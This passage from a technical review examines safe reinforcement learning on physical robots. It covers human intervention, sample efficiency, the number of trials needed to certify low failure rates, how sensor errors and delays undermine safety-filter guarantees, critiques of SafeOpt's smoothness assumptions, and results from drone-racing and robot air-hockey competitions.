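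Other recent systems learn when to intervene. In *UniIntervene* (2026), an arm learned five tasks with 57% less human intervention than HIL-SERL, and its average success rate was 8.6% higher. Its successor, *UniIntervene++* (2026), trains the intervention agent together with the policy but keeps human override as an external safety layer. *ReF-HIL* (2026) still starts each of its five tasks with 20 demonstrations and relies on human corrections afterwards. Human help is falling, but a person is still responsible for stopping the robot in these experiments.

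Resets are easier to automate on some tasks than on others, and a policy can't undo damage such as a broken glass. SERL's second policy carries the object back to its starting bin, so the arm can practise both directions without help. The A1 used a learned policy to get up after falling, but a person had to pick it up when it reached the edge of the training area. It received no reward while its feet were off the ground.

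### What saves samples

These systems differ most from on-policy algorithms such as PPO and CPO in how they use old data. PPO and CPO discard their data after an update, while Smith and colleagues' robot stores every transition and updates its critic 20 times after each action. Without a safeguard, this can make the critic overfit to its early, inaccurate estimates, and in their simulations the robot needed about 30,000 steps to reach the target speed. Limiting the critic's errors with a random selection from a group of critics saved about 5,000 steps, and normalising the values inside the critic's network saved more.

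Demonstrations help most when the reward is rare. Suppose an arm has to find a 1 mm opening somewhere in a square with 10 cm sides. The square contains 10,000 patches of that size, so random probing would seldom earn any reward. SERL and HIL-SERL start with successful examples in memory and draw half of every training batch from them, so the critic can learn from successes before the arm has any of its own. Imitation alone worked far less well on the circuit board task, where SERL, given 20 demonstrations, succeeded about ten times as often as a policy trained to copy 100.

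A model of the dynamics can save robot time by generating extra practice. Smith and colleagues describe one such method, which taught the same type of robot to walk in about an hour and 72,000 steps. Their own method uses no model and took a third of the time, so fast learning doesn't always require one. In safe learning, where the model is also used to check policies in advance, SBSRL's race car needed only 75 episodes per run in addition to its recorded driving.

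Prior knowledge can also reduce what the robot has to learn. SafeOpt tuned a drone's controller in 30 trials because it had only two unknown gains. Smith and colleagues restricted each leg joint to a range around a standing pose. Without this restriction, the simulated robot made no progress. SERL and HIL-SERL use a vision network already trained on ordinary photographs, so the arm doesn't have to learn to see from its own attempts.

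### When caution costs time and when it saves it

Whether a safety measure slows learning depends partly on where the engineer puts it. In the SERL example, a 1 mm limit applies inside the fast controller, which runs 100 times for each action of the policy. The target can therefore move up to 10 cm per action in free air, while the contact force stays low. If the same limit applied to the policy's actions, the hand would need 100 actions, or ten seconds, to travel 10 cm. Luo and colleagues expect that such small actions would make learning extremely slow or unstable.

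AutoSERL shows the same trade-off in how often it corrects the arm. Learning slowed when it made corrections at a distance of 5 mm instead of 2 cm, because the arm had too little room to explore. It also slowed at 4 cm, because the corrections came too late to give enough guidance. On a task that involved opening a drawer, performance peaked after about 19,500 steps and then declined if the corrections continued, partly because the policy came to depend on them. AutoSERL therefore stops correcting the arm permanently once an episode succeeds with fewer than ten corrections. The arm can then improve on the human demonstration, and in one test it took 54 steps instead of 99.

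Avoiding falls can also save a lot of time, because the robot has to be reset after each one. In Daneshmand and colleagues' simulated Go1 experiment, PPO fell about 17,500 times over 16 million steps and SafeExplorer fell 830 times. At 20 Hz, the steps alone would take 222 hours. If each reset took two minutes, PPO's falls would add 582 hours and SafeExplorer's would add 28. SafeExplorer would finish in less than a third of the time PPO needed, even if no fall broke anything. This comparison leaves out the training of SafeExplorer's recovery controller.

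The theoretical bounds don't reflect this saving because they count only samples. They do include the extra samples needed to meet a strict constraint, which the hardware experiments without formal guarantees did not have to collect. It is therefore unclear how long HIL-SERL's tasks would take if the arm also had to stay within a proven limit on failures.

### Showing that the finished policy is safe

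A policy can learn a task in an hour and still need days of testing. The 300 failure-free episodes that show a failure rate below 1% are only a start, because the number grows as the limit gets stricter. If trials are independent, a policy with failure rate $p$ gets through $n$ of them without a failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. For 95% confidence, this probability must be at most 5%:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

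For a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, this gives 2,995 trials, or about 4,700 if the test plan allows one failure.

The published success rates fall well short of this. AutoSERL's 50 successes in 50 attempts show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate on a task is below 5.8%. For SERL's 100 out of 100, the limit is 3.0%. HIL-SERL's policies assembled a complete shelf in 10 out of 10 attempts, which is compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%. These are enough attempts to show that the robots learned their tasks. Most failures in these tests would be harmless, such as a plug that doesn't go in.

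Testing a policy over thousands of attempts can take longer than learning it. HIL-SERL's policies took 5.4 seconds per attempt on average, so 3,000 test attempts would take 4.5 hours, or about 13 hours with a 10-second reset after each. Most of the skills took no more than 2.5 hours to learn. The difference is greater for walking. At 20 Hz, a 1,000-step episode lasts 50 seconds, so testing a walking policy that was learned in 20 minutes would take about 42 hours over 3,000 episodes.

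The techniques that speed up learning don't shorten this test. A learner can use data from an earlier policy or from a person's demonstrations, but these are weak evidence of how often the final policy fails. The test conditions also have to match those in which the robot will work. Three thousand successful insertions with the socket in the same place are little evidence that the robot can handle a socket that moves.

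Even a policy that meets the requirement can fail the test. If its true failure rate is 1 in 10,000, a tenth of the allowed rate, the robot has about a 26% chance of at least one failure in 3,000 trials.

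## Whether the guarantees hold on physical robots

A proof could replace much of this testing, because it covers every run that meets its assumptions, including runs that nobody has tried. Engineers can check some assumptions on the robot, such as how long its motors take to respond. They usually have to guess others, such as how smooth an unknown function is. If they guess wrong, the proof is still correct but doesn't apply to that robot.

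### Measurement errors, delays and disturbances

Brunke and colleagues assume in their survey that the controller gets direct, possibly noisy, measurements of the robot's state, and they leave out the problem of estimating that state. A filter that treats such a measurement as exact can act too late. Suppose the car from the earlier examples drives towards a wall at 3 m/s with brakes that deliver 3 m/s², but its speed sensor reads 2.8 m/s. A filter that brakes at the last possible moment waits until the wall is $2.8^2/6 = 1.31$ m away. The car needs 1.5 m to stop, so a 7% measurement error makes it hit the wall at about 1.1 m/s.

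The filter formulas also assume that an action takes effect immediately. *A Retrospective on the Robot Air Hockey Challenge* (Liu, Günster and colleagues, 2024) reports a delay of about 40 ms on two industrial arms from gathering the observation, computing the action and carrying it out. Teams had trained their policies in a simulator without this delay, so motions that were reasonable in simulation could be unsafe on the arms. The car travels 12 cm in 40 ms, so if the filter commands full braking exactly 1.5 m from the wall, the car hits it at about 0.85 m/s.

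An engineer who has measured these errors can allow for them by making the filter brake 12 cm earlier and assume the highest speed consistent with the sensor reading. This makes the robot more cautious but keeps the guarantee valid. Thumm and colleagues' filter already includes a bound on measurement errors.

A limit on disturbances is harder to obtain because it can't be determined from a robot's own records. Suppose an engineer records 100 gusts of wind and takes the strongest as the limit. If the next 100 gusts come from the same conditions, the strongest of all 200 is equally likely to be in either set, so there is a 50% chance that at least one of the new gusts will exceed the limit. The engineer can add a margin, but can't tell from the records how large it has to be.

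### Filters without a solution

A filter's optimisation problem can lose its solution when a gust or a measurement error puts the robot in a state where no available action satisfies all the constraints. Engineers often avoid this by softening the constraint. They let the filter exceed the limit by an amount $\varepsilon$ and charge a price $\rho$ for it:

$$\min_{u,\;\varepsilon\ge 0}\ \lVert u-u_{\text{learner}}\rVert^2+\rho\,\varepsilon \quad\text{subject to}\quad c(x,u)\le\varepsilon .$$

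This problem always has a solution, but the solution may break the rule. If the penalty for breaking the rule is high enough, the filter will usually break it only when no solution satisfies it. Brunke and colleagues still place softened constraints at level I, where the method only encourages safety. A filter with a level III proof can therefore be only a level I method when it runs on the robot with softened constraints.

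*Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) reports far fewer constraint violations during training when a filter corrected the learner's actions, even though the constraints were softened. The trained controllers flew a figure of eight on a real Crazyflie drone five times per setting and earned up to 20% more reward than the baseline. The flights show that the filter was useful, but they did not test a hard guarantee.

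### The smoothness bound in SafeOpt

SafeOpt's safety proof depends on $\beta$, the width of its confidence interval in standard deviations. $\beta$ is a sum of terms that includes $B$, the assumed limit on the unknown function's complexity, as measured by its norm in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS norm). A function with an RKHS norm of 10 therefore needs a $\beta$ of at least 10.

Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that practical versions skip this calculation and set $\beta$ to 2, 3 or 4, which invalidates the safety guarantee. As far as they know, every implementation before theirs used a shortcut of this kind.

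The earlier six-gain drone example shows why engineers take the shortcut. After a first trial at gain 1, a $\beta$ of 2 was just small enough to certify gain 2. If $\beta$ is above about 2.5, the lower bound for gain 2 falls below the safety threshold, and the drone can never leave gain 1.

To test whether the shortcut matters, Fiedler and colleagues generated 100 random functions with a known norm of 10. They drew 10,000 sets of noisy measurements from each function and fitted a Gaussian process to every set. With $\beta = 2$, the true function left the interval at some point in 27% of cases on average, and the rate varied widely between functions. A Gaussian process can therefore be badly calibrated too, even when the engineer has chosen the correct kernel.

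They then ran 10,000 complete searches for each function, with 20 trials per search. Where the algorithm calculated $\beta$ properly, they set the permitted probability of a violation to 1%. The table's last column gives the score of the best setting found as a share of the highest possible score, with both measured from the safety threshold.

| Version | Searches that never started | Searches with a violation | Violations on the worst function | Final performance |
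|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, $\beta = 2$ | 1.9% | 3.95% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, norm assumed to be 2.5 | 3.2% | 0.86% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, correct norm of 10 | 30.4% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| SafeOpt, norm assumed to be 20 | 68.3% | 0% | 0% | 76.7% |
| LoSBO | 0.02% | 0% | 0% | 90.9% |

With $B$ set to the correct norm, no search tried an unsafe setting. With $B$ four times too low, the average violation rate was under 1%, but the theorem's 1% limit applies to each function separately, and the worst function had a rate of 13.4%. With $B$ twice too high, two thirds of the searches could not start. An engineer therefore has to guess $B$ quite accurately, and Fiedler and colleagues know of no way to derive it from what people realistically know about a machine. The engineer can't find it by trial and error either, because even the first trial has to be safe.

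These functions are synthetic, and a real drone's may be smoother. Fiedler and colleagues acknowledge that SafeOpt with a guessed $\beta$ has worked on robots. Those successes don't contradict their results, because a method that tries an unsafe setting in 3.95% of searches would still complete ten searches in a row without a violation about two thirds of the time.

### A limit on the rate of change, and its critics

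Fiedler and colleagues' remedy, LoSBO, no longer uses the Gaussian process to decide what is safe. It returns to the rule that Turchetta and colleagues used for their rover, with an allowance for measurement error, and adds a setting $a$ to the safe set if

$$y - E - L\,d(a',a) \ge h ,$$

where $y$ is the score just measured at setting $a'$, $E$ is the largest possible measurement error, $L$ is the fastest the score can change, $d$ is the distance between the two settings and $h$ is the safety threshold. The Gaussian process still chooses which safe setting to try next, so a bad model wastes trials but can't cause a violation. If $E$ and $L$ are correct, every trial is safe with certainty, not just with high probability.

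For the drone, suppose $E$ is 0.05 and the score can change by at most 0.5 per gain step. A score of 1.2 at gain 1 then certifies settings up to $(1.2-0.05-0.2)/0.5 = 1.9$ steps away, which includes gain 2 but not gain 3.

An engineer can discuss a number like $L$ with somebody who knows the machine, which is hardly possible with an RKHS norm. But LoSBO achieved its perfect record in the table using an $L$ that Fiedler and colleagues computed from the true function and then increased by 10%, which nobody can do for a real robot. LoSBO also lacks SafeOpt's proof that the search eventually finds the best setting it can safely reach.

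Noise can also push the measured score of a barely safe setting below the threshold, which looks like a violation and might trigger an emergency stop. Fiedler and colleagues therefore set $E$ to twice the true noise limit in their tests.

*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) argues that engineers don't know the noise limit or $L$ either, and that estimating $L$ is about as hard as estimating the norm. Its algorithm deliberately over-estimates the norm, and the paper proves that the resulting search is safe. *PACSBO* (2024) also removes the need to know the norm in advance. In *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025), Fiedler's group still held that nobody can currently ensure that algorithms like SafeOpt are safe in practice as long as their safety depends on a numerical limit on the norm.

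A finite number of trials cannot rule out a narrow, deep drop between two settings that the robot has tried. Any method that learns the limit from data must therefore also assume something about which functions can occur. LoSBO's assumption is easier to understand than the others, though no weaker, so an engineer is more likely to notice when it is wrong.

### A drone race that planners won

Each of these experiments tested a method on a problem its inventors had chosen, whereas competitions test different approaches on the same robot under rules someone else wrote. *A Remote Sim2real Aerial Competition* (Teetaert, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes one held at the IROS robotics conference in 2022 to compare control methods with reinforcement learning. Teams wrote software to fly a Crazyflie drone through a series of gates to a target without hitting the gates or other obstacles. The drone's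 mass could differ from its stated value, and the software received a gate's exact position only when the drone was within half a metre of it.

The competition had four simulated levels and a final stage on real drones. A flight counted as successful only if it had no collisions and broke no limits. Teams earned points for fast successful flights and separate points for keeping flight, learning and computing time low. The organisers ran each of the top three solutions ten times on the real drone.

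| Team | Approach | Flight time in simulation | Flight time on the robot | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H² | Smooth curves through the gates, with a new plan near each gate | About 11 s | About 11 s | 150 |
| Ekuflie | Repeated optimisation with a model of the drone | 10 to 11.5 s | About 21 s | 115 |
| USTC | Path planning, with a neural network that estimated the drone's mass | 9.7 to 12.5 s | 15.9 s | 85 |

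None of the three teams used reinforcement learning. The only learned part was USTC's mass estimator, trained on records of 16 flights. All three teams knew roughly where the gates and obstacles would be and how far they could move, and relied on an existing on-board controller to follow their commands. The winning entry used this large amount of prior knowledge in the simplest way.

Ekuflie's simulator set no time limit on the team's calculations. On the real drone, a solution existed, but calculating it probably took too long for the control loop to run at its intended rate, and the software fell back on a slower, more conservative controller. This fallback, which the team had programmed, kept the drone safe, but the drone took about twice as long as in simulation.

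The competition is weak evidence against reinforcement learning on harder tasks, because its rules discouraged learning. One participant noted that the scoring penalised teams for time spent on learning, and that the scenarios were too similar to require it. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the competition's relevance to learning at 3.1, compared with 4.5 for robotics. The result suggests that an engineer should try a planner first when there is a good model of the robot and the obstacles' positions are roughly known.

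### Air hockey on industrial arms

The Robot Air Hockey Challenge, held at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2023, was more favourable to learning. Two KUKA arms play against each other, and each has to keep its mallet within 2 cm of the correct height while moving fast. Teams trained their software in an ideal simulator, and the organisers evaluated it in a modified one with measurement noise, disturbances to the puck and moments when the system lost track of it. Each team could run this evaluation only once a day, as if it had limited access to a real robot.

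In the qualifying stage, the arm had to hit the puck into the goal, defend against a shot and move the puck into a good position, with 1,000 attempts at each task. An entry received penalty points whenever an attempt broke a limit on the mallet's position, the joints or the computing time. The organisers considered an entry ready for deployment if it had at most 500 points in each task. The table shows four of the teams and the organisers' baseline.

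| Entry | Approach | Hit | Defend | Prepare | Penalty points in the worst task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AiRLIHockey | Optimal control with learned components | 54.9% | 84.5% | 90.3% | 327.5 |
| Air-HocKIT | Five PPO policies with hand-written switching rules | 52.2% | 79.0% | 68.6% | 341 |
| SpaceR | One policy, trained on a learned model of the game | 14.4% | 47.8% | 47.8% | 221 |
| RL3_polimi | Separate learned skills with hand-written switching rules | 22.7% | 61.6% | 36.2% | 920 |
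| Baseline | Reinforcement learning with ATACOM | 18.4% | 36.1% | 30.1% | 33 |

ATACOM, the constraint-manifold method, comes with a proof that the arm stays within its limits. In the modified simulator it still broke some, though far fewer than the successful teams' entries. RL3_polimi also used ATACOM for its defender, which collected only 1.5 penalty points while stopping 61.6% of shots. For other skills, the team tuned hand-written rules by trial and error, and its hitter collected 920. The two tasks differ in difficulty, but the contrast suggests that building the limits into the actions helped a great deal. (The only entry without any penalty points never scored in the hitting task.)

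Liu and colleagues, who organised the challenge, conclude that subtracting reward for violations keeps a robot within its limits in situations like those it trained on, but may fail catastrophically in others. They also switched on the simulator's errors one at a time to see which reduced success rates. A wrong model of the arm made little difference, because the arm's controller corrects most of the resulting error. Losing track of the puck and disturbances to its motion reduced success rates the most. On this task, good measurements therefore mattered more to performance than an accurate model of the arm, although much of the theory concentrates on the assumption that the model is accurate.

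AiRLIHockey won all eleven of its games in the tournament, and SpaceR and Air-HocKIT came second and third. The winning team supplied more knowledge than the other two. Its software had separate models for the puck sliding, hitting the wall and hitting the mallet, with parameters learned from simulated data. An optimiser worked out good shots in advance, a neural network learned to reproduce them fast enough for play, and hand-written rules chose between attack and defence. SpaceR's policy learned the whole game by playing against copies of itself, but it chose only a target point on the table. A conventional calculation converted that point into joint movements and kept the mallet at the right height.

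The organisers then put the top three entries on the real arms and recorded two full games. Every team's software performed much worse than in simulation. The organisers had to tune it by hand, so they did not count this stage in the ranking. They also added their own safety layer, which checked each command before the arm carried it out. It corrected small errors in height and moved the arm back to its starting position if the mallet flipped over. A gas spring and a foam core in the mallet absorbed some of the remaining error.

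Two of the entries were trained mainly by reinforcement learning, and both played complete games. But the arms' safety depended on known table dimensions, a hand-written filter and a soft mallet, which the organisers considered essential because the delays made some of the policies' motions unsafe.

### How much the hardware record can show

Gu and colleagues' 2022 survey found mostly simulations, but the evidence from physical robots has grown since then. The 2020 surgical robot experiment ran a Lagrangian CMDP method only for comparison. SOOPER and SBSRL, both from 2026, enforced a CMDP budget while a neural network policy learned on a real car. These examples don't show how common such experiments are.

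| Method | Robot | Learned on the robot | Repetitions | How the researchers judged safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt (2015) | Small quadrotor | Two gains | 30 trials | Score of each trial against a threshold |
| Recovery RL | Surgical arm | Whole policy | 3 runs per method | Ratio of successes to violations |
| AutoSafe | Cart-pole | Whole policy | 3 runs | Safety throughout learning |
| SOOPER | Small race car | Whole policy, after pretraining | 5 runs | Average cost against a budget |
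| SBSRL | Small race car | Whole policy, after pretraining | 3 runs | Average cost against a budget that allows light contact |
| SPiDR | Small race car, four-legged robot | Nothing | 5 and 10 trials per policy | Average cost against a budget |

The clearest weakness is that the experiments had too few runs. A guarantee that holds with probability 95% applies to whole learning runs, so each run is one test of it, however many episodes the run contains. At 95% confidence, five runs without a violation are compatible with a method that fails in up to 45% of runs, and three are compatible with one that fails in up to 63%. To support the 95% guarantee at the same confidence level, researchers would need 59 runs in a row without a failure, and no study in the table came close to that number.

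An average cost also doesn't show how bad the worst episodes were. Researchers already record the cost at every step, so they could report the worst episode and the number of contacts alongside the average with almost no extra work.

Most of these robots also worked in conditions that made the assumptions easier to meet. Both race-car experiments, the 2017 quadrotor experiment by Fisac and colleagues and both competitions used motion capture, in which cameras around the room track the robot or the objects near it. Motion capture comes close to the exact state measurement that the proofs require, but a robot in a hospital corridor would not have it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up leaves out perception, one of the most important problems in robotics. In Kim and colleagues' experiment with the hot wax, replacing a good sensor with a poor one made a safety filter fail in most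 trials.

The small drones and cars are cheap to repair and unlikely to hurt anyone, so it makes sense to start with them, and researchers can accept a first run whose safety depends on a guess. The air hockey arms are heavier and more expensive, and the organisers did not rely on the policies to be safe. They also ruled out learning on the arms, partly because an engineer had to supervise the set-up. People also had to bring the race cars back after each episode, so these experiments don't show how a robot would behave if it had to recover and continue by itself.

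Researchers could learn more from a few runs by breaking an assumption on purpose, as Fisac and colleagues did when they switched on a fan near their drone. To test the other assumptions, they could add 40 ms of delay, shift the position measurements by a few centimetres or load the car with extra weight, and record how large each error can get before the robot violates its constraint.
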